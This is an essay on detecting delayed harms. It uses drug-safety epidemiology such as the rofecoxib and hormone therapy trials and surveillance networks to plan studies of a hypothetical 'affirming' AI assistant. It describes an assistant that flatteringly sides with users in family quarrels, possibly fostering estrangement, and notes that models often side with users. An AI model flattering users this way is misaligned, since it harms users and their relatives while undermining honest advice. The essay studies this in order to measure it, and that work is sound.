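The first strong evidence of harm came from a trial called VIGOR, which Merck ran to show the benefit to the stomach. It gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach and bowel problems, according to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, or about 20 people against 4. These rates come from Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting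 System Databases?*

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. The trial's investigators favoured the naproxen explanation. But for rofecoxib to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five, while aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. With only 24 heart attacks in the trial, chance could explain part of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of heart attack rates between the two groups runs from about 1.7 to 15, and even a ratio of 1.7 would require naproxen to prevent about 40% of heart attacks. The naproxen explanation was therefore weak from the start, although VIGOR couldn't show how large rofecoxib's own effect was.

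People still disagree about when the evidence became sufficient. *Reporting bias in medical research* dates published concerns to 2001 and describes a 2002 analysis, using unpublished FDA data, that found significantly more serious heart and clotting events on rofecoxib. Shortly after the withdrawal, Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials and argued that the excess of heart attacks had been clear by the end of 2000. Merck argued that its placebo-controlled trials had not shown such an excess. Nearly half of the heart attacks in the pooled data for 2000 came from VIGOR, so the dispute was still partly about naproxen. After VIGOR, the FDA had wanted a warning on the label. *Why are there deadly drugs?* (Lexchin, 2015) recounts that more than a year of negotiation with Merck produced only an entry under "precautions".

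The APPROVe trial, which ended the argument over whether rofecoxib harmed the heart, compared the drug with a placebo to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Patients on rofecoxib had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on the placebo, and the increase appeared after 18 months of treatment. Merck then withdrew the drug.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in the APPROVe trial and multiplies it by 80 million users to get a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide. This is probably much too high, because many users took rofecoxib only for short periods, and in the paper's British data the risk rose significantly only after three months of continuous use.

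Voluntary reports contributed almost nothing. Patadia and colleagues found that the first report in VigiBase to blame rofecoxib for an acute heart attack came in late 2003. The usual statistic crossed its threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had gone. VigiBase eventually received 2,422 such reports, and 93% of them described heart attacks from before the withdrawal. Doctors had seen these patients and thought of other causes, or had not bothered to report until the news gave them a reason. (The search terms that the paper lists don't include plain "myocardial infarction", so there may have been some earlier reports that it missed.)

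Heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib had been in medical records all along. Patadia and colleagues searched the records of about 30 million people in four European countries and found that, by the third quarter of 2000, the heart attack rate was 4.5 times as high during use of the drug as without it. The ratio later settled at around 2. Their method did not correct for confounding, so the early figure may partly reflect how ill the first users were.

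Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records and two study designs that handle confounding differently. The first compared rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with other rofecoxib users, and would have detected the harm after the drug had been on the market for three years. The second compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, and would have detected the harm after two years. However, the second design exaggerates the risk while a drug's use is growing, as rofecoxib's was in those years. The researchers also knew which drug and which illness to examine, which nobody would have known in 2001 without VIGOR.

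### Hormone therapy after the menopause

Researchers had a great deal of evidence about hormone therapy before its harm was recognised, but most of it was misleading. American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. Women took hormones for hot flushes and other symptoms, and increasingly because doctors thought they protected the heart. Dozens of observational studies, in which researchers record what people choose to take instead of assigning it, had found 40% to 50% less heart disease among users. The hormones also lowered "bad" cholesterol, a surrogate for heart disease risk, which was consistent with those findings.

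The Women's Health Initiative tested this belief by randomly assigning 16,608 American women aged 50 to 79 to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. The researchers planned to follow them for eight and a half years but stopped the tablets in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) reported 29% more heart disease, 41% more strokes and 26% more breast cancer with the hormones than with the placebo, but fewer hip fractures and bowel cancers. The added risk to each woman was small, with about seven extra cases of heart disease and eight extra breast cancers a year among 10,000 users.

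The result for heart disease was less certain than people often remember. After adjusting for the researchers' repeated looks at the data, the plausible range ran from 15% less heart disease to 97% more. The drug may therefore have had no effect on heart disease, but the range excludes the 40% reduction that had helped to sell it.

The two illnesses also appeared at different times. The table gives the number of women diagnosed in each year of the trial. The two groups were of similar size.

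| Year of trial | Heart disease, hormones | Heart disease, placebo | Breast cancer, hormones | Breast cancer, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 23 | 11 | 17 |
| 2 | 36 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 28 | 23 |
| 4 | 25 | 24 | 40 | 22 |
| 5 | 23 | 9 | 34 | 12 |
| 6 and later | 17 | 18 | 27 | 20 |

In the first three years of the trial, there were 65 breast cancers in the hormone group and 70 in the placebo group. If the trial had ended then, the results might have been reassuring. In the next two years, there were 74 in the hormone group and 34 in the placebo group. Figures for individual years are noisy, as the heart disease figures for year 5 suggest, but the trend in breast cancer was statistically significant.

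The early risk to the heart helps explain why so many observational studies went wrong. *Point*, an article on this problem in epidemiology, notes that they mostly enrolled women who were already taking hormones. This left out women who had a heart attack soon after starting, and the users who remained had already passed the dangerous period. Hormone users also tended to be healthier to begin with, which confounded the comparison with non-users. When researchers accounted for how long women had been on hormones, the observational studies and the trials largely agreed. *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research* (Prentice, 2008) found that both showed an early rise in heart disease and a later one in breast cancer.

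Later analyses suggested that the effect on heart disease might depend on when women start hormones. The women in the trial were 63 on average, while many women start in their early fifties. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2007) combined this trial with a parallel one of oestrogen alone and divided the women by time since menopause. Compared with women not given hormones, those given them had 24% less heart disease if they were within ten years of menopause, 10% more at 10 to 19 years and 28% more after that. The reduction in the first group could easily have been chance, and the trend across the three groups did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. Strokes were more common with hormones regardless of how long after menopause women started them.

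Some doctors concluded that hormones protect the heart if women start early enough. However, according to NEJM's summary of the 2007 analysis, the apparent benefit came mainly from oestrogen taken alone. A longer follow-up, *Menopausal hormone therapy and health outcomes* (2013), counted all the main illnesses together and found that the combined tablet caused 12 extra cases a year per 10,000 women even at ages 50 to 59. It advised against hormones for preventing chronic disease but considered them appropriate for some women's symptoms. *Menopausal hormone therapy and long-term all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (Manson, Aragaki and Rossouw, 2017) found no difference in deaths after 18 years, so monitoring only deaths would have missed both the harms and the benefits.

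### Background frequency and latency

The table below sorts these harms by how common the illness is without the drug and how long it takes to appear. Thalidomide is in the first row because the limb defects it caused are otherwise very rare and were visible within months of exposure. Hormone therapy appears twice because it caused both an early harm and a late one. The last column lists effects that the affirming assistant might plausibly have.

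| Outcome without the drug | Latency | Drug harm | Method that works | Possible effect of the affirming assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Up to about 18 months | Thalidomide and limb defects | Voluntary reports from alert doctors | A user suddenly cuts off a relative in a letter the assistant wrote |
| Rare | Years | DES and vaginal cancer | Case-control study, once a specialist notices a cluster | A will disinherits a relative and cites the assistant's opinion of her |
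| Common | Up to about 18 months | Rofecoxib and heart attacks, hormone therapy and heart disease | Randomised trial, or comparison within medical records | Less willingness to apologise, less satisfaction with friends |
| Common | Years | Hormone therapy and breast cancer | Large trial lasting years, or long follow-up from the first exposure | Estrangement, lasting loneliness, weaker skill at resolving conflict |

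If a drug causes a rare illness, the cases stand out even years later, and the delay mainly makes it harder to trace them to the drug. Extra cases of a common illness can be detected only by comparing people who took the drug with people who did not, and if the cases take years to appear, the two groups must stay comparable for that long.

More of the assistant's plausible harms fall in the last row than in any other, largely because of how a norm works. DES damaged tissue in an unusual way and left a tumour that a pathologist could identify under a microscope. The assistant affects the man only through thoughts that people also have without an assistant. A loyal friend might also tell him that his sister had been unfair, and an estrangement after the friend's advice would look the same as one after the assistant's. Quarrels also damage a relationship slowly, since most siblings forgive each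 other many times before one gives up.

A trial to study estrangement would be very expensive. Suppose that over three years estrangement affects 3% of people with a neutral assistant and 3.3% of people with an affirming one, the same one-tenth increase as in the earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 53,000 people in each group. The two groups together would be more than six times the number of women given hormones or placebo in the Women's Health Initiative. If two-fifths of each group ignored their assigned assistant, about the same share as the women in the hormone trial who stopped taking their tablets at some point, the number needed would nearly triple. A large developer has enough users for this, but it would have to keep two versions of the default running for three years and then persuade people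 to answer questions about their families.

Loneliness is also common, but it is easier to measure because everyone has some level of it and can answer a questionnaire at any time. A trial with about 400 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, the size Ibrahim and colleagues found for satisfaction with social life. Some loneliness might therefore show up within weeks and belong in the third row. The hormone trial is a reason for caution, because its breast cancer figures were reassuring for three years before the harm appeared.

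Weaker skill at resolving conflict may be the hardest of the three to detect, because nobody records how good people are at it now. By contrast, doctors diagnose breast cancer in the same way whether or not a trial is running, and the Women's Health Initiative required annual mammograms in both groups. Researchers could test conflict resolution in a comparable way by asking people to settle a staged dispute without an assistant, when they start using one and every year after that. Starting age could also matter, as it did for hormones. Someone who starts at 50 has already had decades of practice at making up after a quarrel, but a 14-year-old who always consults the assistant first may never get that practice, and the effect might not be obvious until she shares a home with someone.

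### Effects distinctive enough to notice early

Dividing common outcomes into narrower ones is probably the best way to notice a harm early. Doctors discovered the harm from DES partly because they classify tumours by cell type and by the patient's age. A few dozen extra cases would have gone unnoticed in a count of all cancers in women. "Estrangement" is a similarly broad category. A sudden break between siblings who used to talk every week, with no death, inheritance or addiction to explain it, is much less common, and a family therapist could recognise it as odd.

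Some breaks would also leave evidence that the assistant was involved. The man might send his sister a letter in the assistant's style, or tell her that it agreed with him. Several relatives in different families might receive almost the same sentences. The family therapist would not need a denominator to know that this was new, because nobody could have quoted an AI assistant in a quarrel before AI assistants existed.

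These traces are much better evidence of exposure than of harm. A letter the assistant wrote shows that the man used it, but he might have written an angrier one by himself. Herbst faced the same problem with his patients' mothers, and he solved it by comparing them with 32 other mothers. A similar study of the assistant would start with siblings who suddenly broke off contact, find similar pairs who quarrelled and made up, and compare how often an assistant had advised one of them. It would need people to remember those conversations, or a developer to have kept them.

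## Comparing people who took a drug with people who did not

Herbst had to find out what 40 mothers had taken some twenty years earlier. Drug regulators can now often look this up, because insurers and hospitals keep electronic records of prescriptions and diagnoses. Searching such records for harms, or following a defined group of people, is called active surveillance. Unlike voluntary reports, the records include people who took the drug and stayed well, so regulators can calculate how common a harm is among users. It is harder to find people who didn't take the drug but are otherwise comparable.

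### Three surveillance networks

In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, a US law required the FDA to set up an active surveillance system. The system, Sentinel, began full-scale operation in 2016, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new antibiotic causes liver failure. Staff at Sentinel's operations centre write a program that finds everyone who collected a first prescription for the drug and counts diagnoses of liver failure in the next 90 days. They send the program to the insurers and health systems that hold the records, which are all stored in the same format. Each partner runs it, checks the output and removes direct identifiers before returning the results, as the Sentinel Initiative's *Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA's Sentinel* describes. The centre then combines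 the results from all the partners.

In October 2025 Sentinel held records for 405 million patients with both medical and drug coverage, and was still receiving new data on 138.7 million of them, according to the Sentinel Initiative (2025). The 405 million records covered 1.5 billion years of observation, an average of only 3.7 years each. Some people were counted more than once because they changed insurers. Sentinel also links 13.5 million births to the mothers' records, a link Herbst had to make by hand. But it could find a cancer like the one DES caused only if a daughter's records stayed connected to her mother's for fifteen years or more.

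The Vaccine Safety Datalink is older and smaller. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it up in 1990, and 11 health care organisations now supply its records. Analysts choose the illnesses to watch in advance and compare their rates every week. The monitoring has confirmed some harms. CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* lists a 2010 study of a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Small children who had it were about twice as likely to have a seizure with fever 7 to 10 days later as those who had the chickenpox vaccine in a separate injection. That was one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses, far too few for a doctor to notice.

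Europe's network, DARWIN EU, dates from 2022 and also sends partners a standard analysis to run on their own records. By February 2026 it had 40 partners in 18 European countries and covered more than 250 million patients, according to the EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making* (2026). In the preceding year the agency considered 108 research topics for studies of this kind, through DARWIN EU and other contracts, and found nearly 80% of them feasible. Even with this many patients, the available data couldn't answer about a fifth of the questions.

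### Looking every week

Weekly looks multiply false alarms here too, as they do with voluntary reports. If the analyst adds each week's data to the total and tests it at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 32%. (It is lower than for separate weekly tests because successive totals share most of their data.)

The Datalink's founders chose sequential tests, which factories already used to monitor production. A common version today is the maximised sequential probability ratio test. Let c be the number of cases so far and μ the number to expect if the vaccine is harmless. When c is larger than μ, the test calculates

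LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

This log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the data fit a raised risk than no raised risk. The analyst sets a threshold in advance so that the probability of ever crossing it by chance is 5%. If monitoring will end once 10 cases would be expected without a raised risk, the threshold is about 3.5. At the end of monitoring, it would take 20 cases to cross that threshold. An analyst who checked the data only once, at the end, would need 16. Repeated checking therefore means that a real harm has to produce a few more cases before anyone acts.

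These tests also assume that last month's data will not change, but hospitals correct diagnoses and insurers receive late claims. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* tries to solve this problem.

A sequential test protects only against errors due to chance. When the Datalink's developers tried their method on old data, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer, purer one that was supposed to be gentler. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* traces this to a strong trend over time in the recorded seizure rate, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. Children who got the newer vaccine had lived in years when the sites recorded more seizures, so more data of the same kind would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

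### A harmless drug that looks harmful

The most common form of this problem in drug studies is confounding by indication, where the reason people take a drug also makes them more likely to get ill. Suppose 20,000 people have a lung disease, half with severe cases and half with mild ones. Each year 10% of the severe cases and 2% of the mild ones go into hospital. A new drug does not change these rates, but doctors give it to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

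| | In hospital, took the drug | In hospital, did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |
| Mild disease | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 160 of 8,000 (2%) |
| All patients | 840 of 10,000 (8.4%) | 360 of 10,000 (3.6%) |

The drug appears to make hospital treatment 2.3 times as likely. But if researchers know how ill each patient is, they can compare patients who are equally ill, and the effect disappears.

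However, records often don't show severity well. Suppose half of the severe patients are recorded as mild. Among all patients recorded as mild, 440 of the 6,000 who took the drug go into hospital (7.3%), against 260 of the 9,000 who didn't (2.9%). Even after the researcher adjusts for recorded severity, the harmless drug appears to make hospitalization 2.5 times as likely in this group. The bias can also make a drug look safer than it is, as it did with hormone therapy, which healthier women were more likely to take.

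### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to compare people who start the drug with people who start a similar one for the same condition. Both groups were ill enough for a doctor to treat them. Following each person from their first prescription also catches early harms, which the observational studies of hormone therapy mostly missed. Researchers usually match the two groups on a propensity score, a person's estimated chance of getting one drug instead of the other, given everything in the records. The comparison shows only which drug is worse, so it will miss a harm that both cause equally.

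Similarly, because people who get vaccinated differ from people who don't, many of the Datalink's current analyses compare vaccinated people with other vaccinated people, according to slides from the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene (2026). A typical analysis compares people vaccinated in the last three weeks with people vaccinated a few weeks earlier. This works well for a harm that appears quickly, such as a seizure, but if a harm took two years to appear, both groups would be equally exposed and the comparison would show no difference.

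A self-controlled study compares each person with himself at another time, so it needs no second group. Suppose 100 people have a stroke over two years, and each took a drug for six of the 24 months. If the drug is harmless, about 25 of the strokes should happen while people are taking it. If 40 do, the monthly rate is twice as high on the drug (40/6) as off it (60/18). Genes, income and temperament can't explain the difference because they stayed the same for each person throughout.

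Anything else that changed when people took the drug could still explain the harm. People take antibiotics when they have an infection, and the infection itself could harm them. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a self-controlled study of one family of antibiotics, therefore also examined other common antibiotics and feverish illness.

The third remedy is target trial emulation. The researcher writes down the randomised trial that would answer the question, including who could join, what each group would take, when follow-up would begin and what would count as an outcome, and then applies these rules to the records. This prevents some common mistakes. For example, if a researcher compares people who took a drug for at least two years with people who never took it, nobody in the first group can have died in the first two years, so the drug seems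 to prolong life. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish study that emulated a trial of when to start dialysis. Like the trial, the study found almost no difference in deaths, while conventional analyses with survivor biases reversed the association. But target trial emulation can't correct for differences in illness severity that nobody recorded.

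Negative controls, the last of the four, measure the bias that remains. A negative control outcome is one that the drug can't plausibly affect. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of a comparison between two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, in which researchers also counted ingrown nails. Neither drug should cause these, so if one group had many more, the groups must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how often they saw a doctor, and any difference in bleeding would be suspect too. Researchers can also keep the outcome and replace the drug with others known not to cause it.

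With enough negative controls a researcher can correct for the bias as well as detect it. Each control yields a ratio that ought to be 1. Let m be the average of the logarithms of these ratios and t their spread, after allowing for chance. If a new study finds a ratio whose logarithm is y, with standard error s, the corrected test statistic is

z = (y − m) / √(s² + t²)

Suppose a study finds a ratio of 2.2 with a standard error of 0.07. The usual test, which sets m and t to zero, gives a z of 11, far above the 1.96 needed for significance. If the negative controls centre on 1.5 with a spread of 0.3, the corrected z is 1.2, which is not significant. Adding patients reduces only s, so z would stay below 1.3 even with an unlimited number of patients.

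### How well the remedies work

*Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) used American health records to test three designs copied from published drug safety studies on drugs that don't cause the harm in question. About 5% of the results should have been statistically significant by chance.

| Design | Harm | Harmless drugs tested | Wrongly significant |
|---|---|---|---|
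| Cohort (follows users and a comparison group) | Acute liver injury | 34 | 17 (50%) |
| Case-control | Bleeding in the upper gut | 46 | 33 (72%) |
| Self-controlled | Bleeding in the upper gut | 46 | 33 (72%) |

The cohort design already used two of the usual protections, comparing people with the same illness and adjusting with propensity scores. The self-controlled design did no better than the case-control design.

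Some of the test drugs made the designs look worse than they are. Sucralfate treats ulcers, so people who take it are bound to have more bleeding, and a sensible researcher would not study it this way. Schuemie and colleagues identified six such drugs or drug groups among their controls for bleeding. Even if all six were among the 33 errors in the case-control results, the results for 27 of the other 40 controls would still be wrong.

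Correcting the results with the formula above reduced false positives to about 5%. When Schuemie and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to published studies, at least 54% of the significant findings were no longer significant. The 54% figure is less certain because it assumes that those studies had biases like the ones in these tests. *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) raises the related objection that the method works only if the biases follow a bell curve whose centre and spread the researcher can estimate correctly.

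Bias may also matter more than repeated looks at the data. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) applied corrections for both to records of H1N1 flu vaccinations from 2009 and 2010. Correcting for bias changed the results more than correcting for repeated looks.

The RCT-DUPLICATE project reached a more encouraging conclusion. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report that the project used American insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials, most of which already had known results. The researchers compared people starting one drug with people starting another, matched them on more than 100 characteristics, and registered every plan before looking at the outcomes. The correlation between their results and the trials' was 0.82, where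 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the rest.

The two projects disagree less than it seems, because Schuemie and colleagues applied a few study designs to dozens of drugs with little adjustment for each one, while RCT-DUPLICATE chose trials that seemed possible to imitate with insurance records and designed each study individually. RCT-DUPLICATE's 0.93 is therefore close to the best these methods can do. The figure may also be slightly too high, because Wang and Schneeweiss defined a "close" imitation after seeing the results.

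Some of the failures have plausible explanations. SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of a diabetes drug, found the same rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths as with a placebo, a ratio of 1.00. Insurance records have no placebo group, so the researchers compared people on the drug with people on a much cheaper, older one. The raw ratio was 0.65, and matching patients on all those characteristics raised it only to 0.81. Richer patients probably got the newer drug, and insurance claims contain little information about wealth. IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for lung disease, found a benefit where the records suggested harm. Many of its participants had to stop their previous treatment when they joined, which may have made them worse, so the trial and the database study measured different things.

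Predicting the result of an unfinished trial is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the method to match a known result. Wang and Schneeweiss (2026) described seven such predictions in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*. Six of the trials had reported results by then, and in four of those the difference from the prediction was small enough to be chance. The best prediction was for SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets in people with diabetes. In the raw records, the drug appeared to nearly halve heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths (0.54). After matching, the estimate was 0.85, and the trial found 0.86.

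Wang and colleagues found weaker agreement in a wider set of 106 comparisons, from many research groups, between a trial and a study imitating it. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close imitations. Agreement was worse when the treatment took time to work, but only eight of the 106 comparisons involved such a delay, and the pattern was not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of explanations tested. Wang and colleagues also excluded all behavioural, educational and policy interventions because they considered them complex, dependent on context and hard to measure. An assistant's advice about a family quarrel is all three, so the record for drugs is at best a rough guide to how well the same methods would work for such advice.

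### The affirming assistant

People already in a serious conflict may prefer an assistant that takes their side, which is another example of confounding by indication. Suppose that one in ten people who ask an AI about family quarrels is in a serious conflict, and that 5.5% of these people become estranged from a relative within a year, against 0.5% of the others. The overall rate is then 1%. If people in serious conflicts make up 12% of the affirming assistant's users instead of 10%, the rate among its users will be 1.1% even if the assistant has no effect. This increase is as large as the entire effect imagined in earlier sections.

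A self-controlled study might suit quick outcomes, such as whether the man apologises within a few days, but not estrangement from his sister. It would control for his temperament, but he consults the assistant most in the weeks when they are getting on worst, so a break between them will tend to follow heavy use whether or not the advice contributed. Any damage would also outlast his use of the assistant, leaving no unaffected period to compare with.

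Comparing users of an affirming assistant with users of a neutral one is more promising. Both groups have taken a quarrel to an AI, so differences between people who do that and people who call a friend do not distort the comparison. But a neutral assistant may be hard to find, because Cheng and colleagues found that models often side with the user. The researcher should also look for people who did not choose their assistant for its manner, because those who want support will tend to choose a product that gives it. Suitable people include those whose assistant came with their phone or was supplied by their employer.

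Emulating a target trial determines whom to count and when to start counting. The man would enter the study on the day he first described a family conflict, and he would stay in his original group even if he later changed assistants or stopped using one. Starting with people who have used the affirming assistant for two years would be a mistake, because some who fell out with their families early may have stopped using it by then, and others may have become heavy users because they had nobody else to talk to.

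This approach has one advantage over most drug studies because the man's first message describes the quarrel before the assistant has said anything about it. A researcher could have people or another model rate how serious the quarrel sounds and how angry he is, then match him with a user of the neutral assistant whose quarrel began in a similar state. Insurance records seldom describe the reason for treatment so directly. The message gives only his side of the quarrel, but the matched user's message has the same limitation.

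Negative controls are harder to choose for an assistant than for a blood thinner. An assistant that makes people less forgiving might affect their friendships, their work and their disputes with neighbours, so none of these is a safe control. Estrangements that happened before the first conversation are safer, because the assistant can't have caused them. If its users already had 10% more of these than the neutral assistant's users, a later difference of 10% would be very weak evidence that the assistant caused harm. A researcher could also compare people who use the two assistants only for tax forms or recipes. If estrangement differs by the same amount between these two groups, affirmation is probably not the cause.

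What survives, then, is the comparison of new users of two similar assistants, designed as a target trial and checked with negative controls. It would need data that no single organisation is likely to hold:

- the exact version and default that each user met, with dates, including any other assistants they used
- the first message about a conflict, and enough later conversations to measure exposure
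- the state of the user's family relationships before that message
- several years of follow-up on contact with relatives, including for people who have stopped using the assistant

Developers have the conversations but don't know the outcomes. Only the users or their relatives can say whether a brother and sister still speak, so the researcher would have to recruit people who agree to answer questions for years and to have their answers linked to their chats. Sentinel's arrangement could ease the privacy problem, since a developer could run the analysis on its own computers and return only totals. The researcher would also have to remember that the sister is affected without using any assistant and could be in the comparison group.

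Even then, the study could detect only a fairly large harm. In RCT-DUPLICATE, 95% of the database results would be expected to fall between about 0.7 and 1.5 times the trial's result. Part of that range is due to chance, which a bigger study would reduce, but the trials were also unusually easy to imitate. With errors of that size, a study of the assistant could detect a 50% increase in a harm but not a 10% increase. To detect a ratio of 1.1, the spread of the remaining bias (t in the formula) would have to be below about 0.05, or 5%, even with millions of users. A narrower outcome, such as the sudden breaks between siblings described earlier, would be easier to study because the assistant could make them several times more common.

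## Population studies of AI's social effects

If the man and his sister stop speaking, that is a bad outcome for both. A study that compares users of the assistant with non-users would put him in the exposed group and her in the unexposed one, so his use of the assistant would worsen the results of both groups. Drug studies seldom have this problem, called interference, because a patient's tablets rarely affect his relatives. It is common in research on air pollution and infectious disease, where researchers often compare whole communities, or the same community at different times, instead of individuals.

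### Exposure without use

Parikh and colleagues propose studying AI in a similar way, borrowing the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from pollution research. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as the man's conversation about his quarrel. Ambient exposure reaches people whether or not they use AI, for example when an insurer uses it to decide their claim or a hospital uses it to set their waiting time. The sister has ambient exposure to the affirming default. A pupil who gets a detention under a lateness rule that the head teacher took from an assistant also has ambient exposure.

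The usual methods for comparing groups assume that one person's exposure doesn't affect anyone else and that everyone exposed receives the same exposure. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates both assumptions. An assistant adapts to each user, so two people who use it every day may encounter quite different behaviour, and the developer may replace the model between a study's first and second questionnaires. The researchers sketch a study that would follow 13- to 17-year-olds with no history of depression for a year, measuring their chatbot use from app logs and self-reports. Like target trial emulation, it would fix in advance whom to include and what to count. It would still have to account for teenagers who turn to a chatbot because they are already becoming depressed.

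(Similar names cover quite different projects. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, wants to score the advice that AI gives to professionals, and Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, follow groups of AI agents instead of people.)

When a study compares users with non-users, interference can raise the risk in both groups. Suppose everyone has one sibling, half of all people use the affirming assistant, and a person's use is unrelated to their sibling's. Without the assistant, 1% of sibling pairs break off contact each year. Each user in a pair adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk. A user therefore has a risk of 1.15%, with 0.1 points added by their own use and an average of 0.05 by their sibling's. A non-user has a risk of 1.05%.

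| Yearly risk of estrangement | No assistant | Users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect only within sibling pairs | 1.00% | 1.15% | 1.05% | 1.10% |
| Effect within pairs, and people in general expect fewer apologies | 1.00% | 1.45% | 1.35% | 1.40% |

In the first row, the assistant causes an extra 10,000 people a year to become estranged in a population of 10 million. A researcher who compares users with non-users finds a difference of 0.1 percentage points, applies it to the 5 million users and estimates 5,000 extra cases. The second row adds a change in custom that raises everyone's risk by another 0.3 points. The harm is now four times as large, but the ratio of users' risk to non-users' risk has fallen from 1.10 to 1.07, so the assistant looks slightly safer than before.

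An assistant that most people use may leave nobody unexposed in this sense, even if many people never open it. Non-users also differ from users. Parikh and colleagues analyse a US survey of 1,163 adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. Comparing users with non-users would therefore partly mean comparing graduates with people who left school early. Developers' records don't solve this problem because they cover only users. Parikh and colleagues liken relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes.

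### Differences in timing

If there is no unexposed group now, there may have been one earlier. The simplest design that uses this is the interrupted time series, which takes regular measurements of a whole population and checks whether they depart from their trend after a known date. Let t be the month, T the month of a model update, and A a marker that is 0 before the update and 1 after it:

outcome in month t = a + b × t + c × A + d × (t − T) × A

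Here a and b describe the trend before the update, c is any sudden jump at the update, and d is any change in slope after it. Dai and colleagues fitted a similar line, without the jump, to the share of forum posts on each topic. Interference doesn't bias the estimates, because the measurements include everyone, but another event around the same month can produce the same jump or change in slope.

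This design is poor at detecting slow harms. Suppose an update eventually raises yearly estrangement from 1% to 1.1%, and the harm takes between one and three years to appear, spread evenly over that time. The rate would stay flat for twelve months, then rise by about 0.004 percentage points a month for two years. A monthly survey of 10,000 people has a random error of about 0.1 points, as large as the entire final effect. Even if a survey were large enough to detect the change in trend, the change would appear a year after the update, when several later versions would be equally plausible causes.

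A staged release provides a comparison group. Suppose a developer gives the affirming default to the students of some universities a year before the others get it. The share of students who have fallen out with a relative rises from 4% to 6% at the early universities and from 5% to 6% at the late ones. The early universities' rise is one point larger, and that point is the estimated effect. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It allows the two groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that without the new default both would have changed by the same amount, which is known as the parallel trends assumption. Releasing the default to whole universities also keeps most interference inside each group, since students mostly affect other students at the same place. (Relatives at home are still a problem.)

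A staged release can reveal more of a delayed harm when the stages are further apart. If latencies again range evenly from one to three years and the default reaches the late group six months after the early group, the groups never differ by more than a quarter of the full effect. With a two-year gap, the difference reaches the full effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update took two days to reach everyone, so the first users had a head start of perhaps a day, which would reveal about one seven-hundredth of a harm this slow. Developers who release gradually do so to catch technical faults, and a few days may be enough for that.

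Researchers can also look for staged exposure that nobody planned. Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes in a product's safety filters and differences between countries' laws. Such differences need to last, though, and Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for only about four weeks in April 2023.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best precedent for this kind of research is *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), which used Facebook's staged rollout across American colleges to estimate the site's effect on students' mental health. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. Between those dates, joining required an email address from a college that Facebook had already admitted.

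They collected the dates for 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list the colleges it had just admitted. The American College Health Association, which had been surveying students about their health since before Facebook existed, matched the dates to more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008. To protect the colleges' privacy, it removed their names and gave only the semester in which each got Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues combined all the survey's questions about recent mental health into one index of poor mental health and estimated

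index = college + survey wave + β × Facebook + student's characteristics + error

The college term accounts for lasting differences between colleges, and the survey-wave term accounts for changes that affected all of them, such as a recession. "Facebook" is 1 if the student's college had Facebook when the survey was taken and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of Facebook's arrival.

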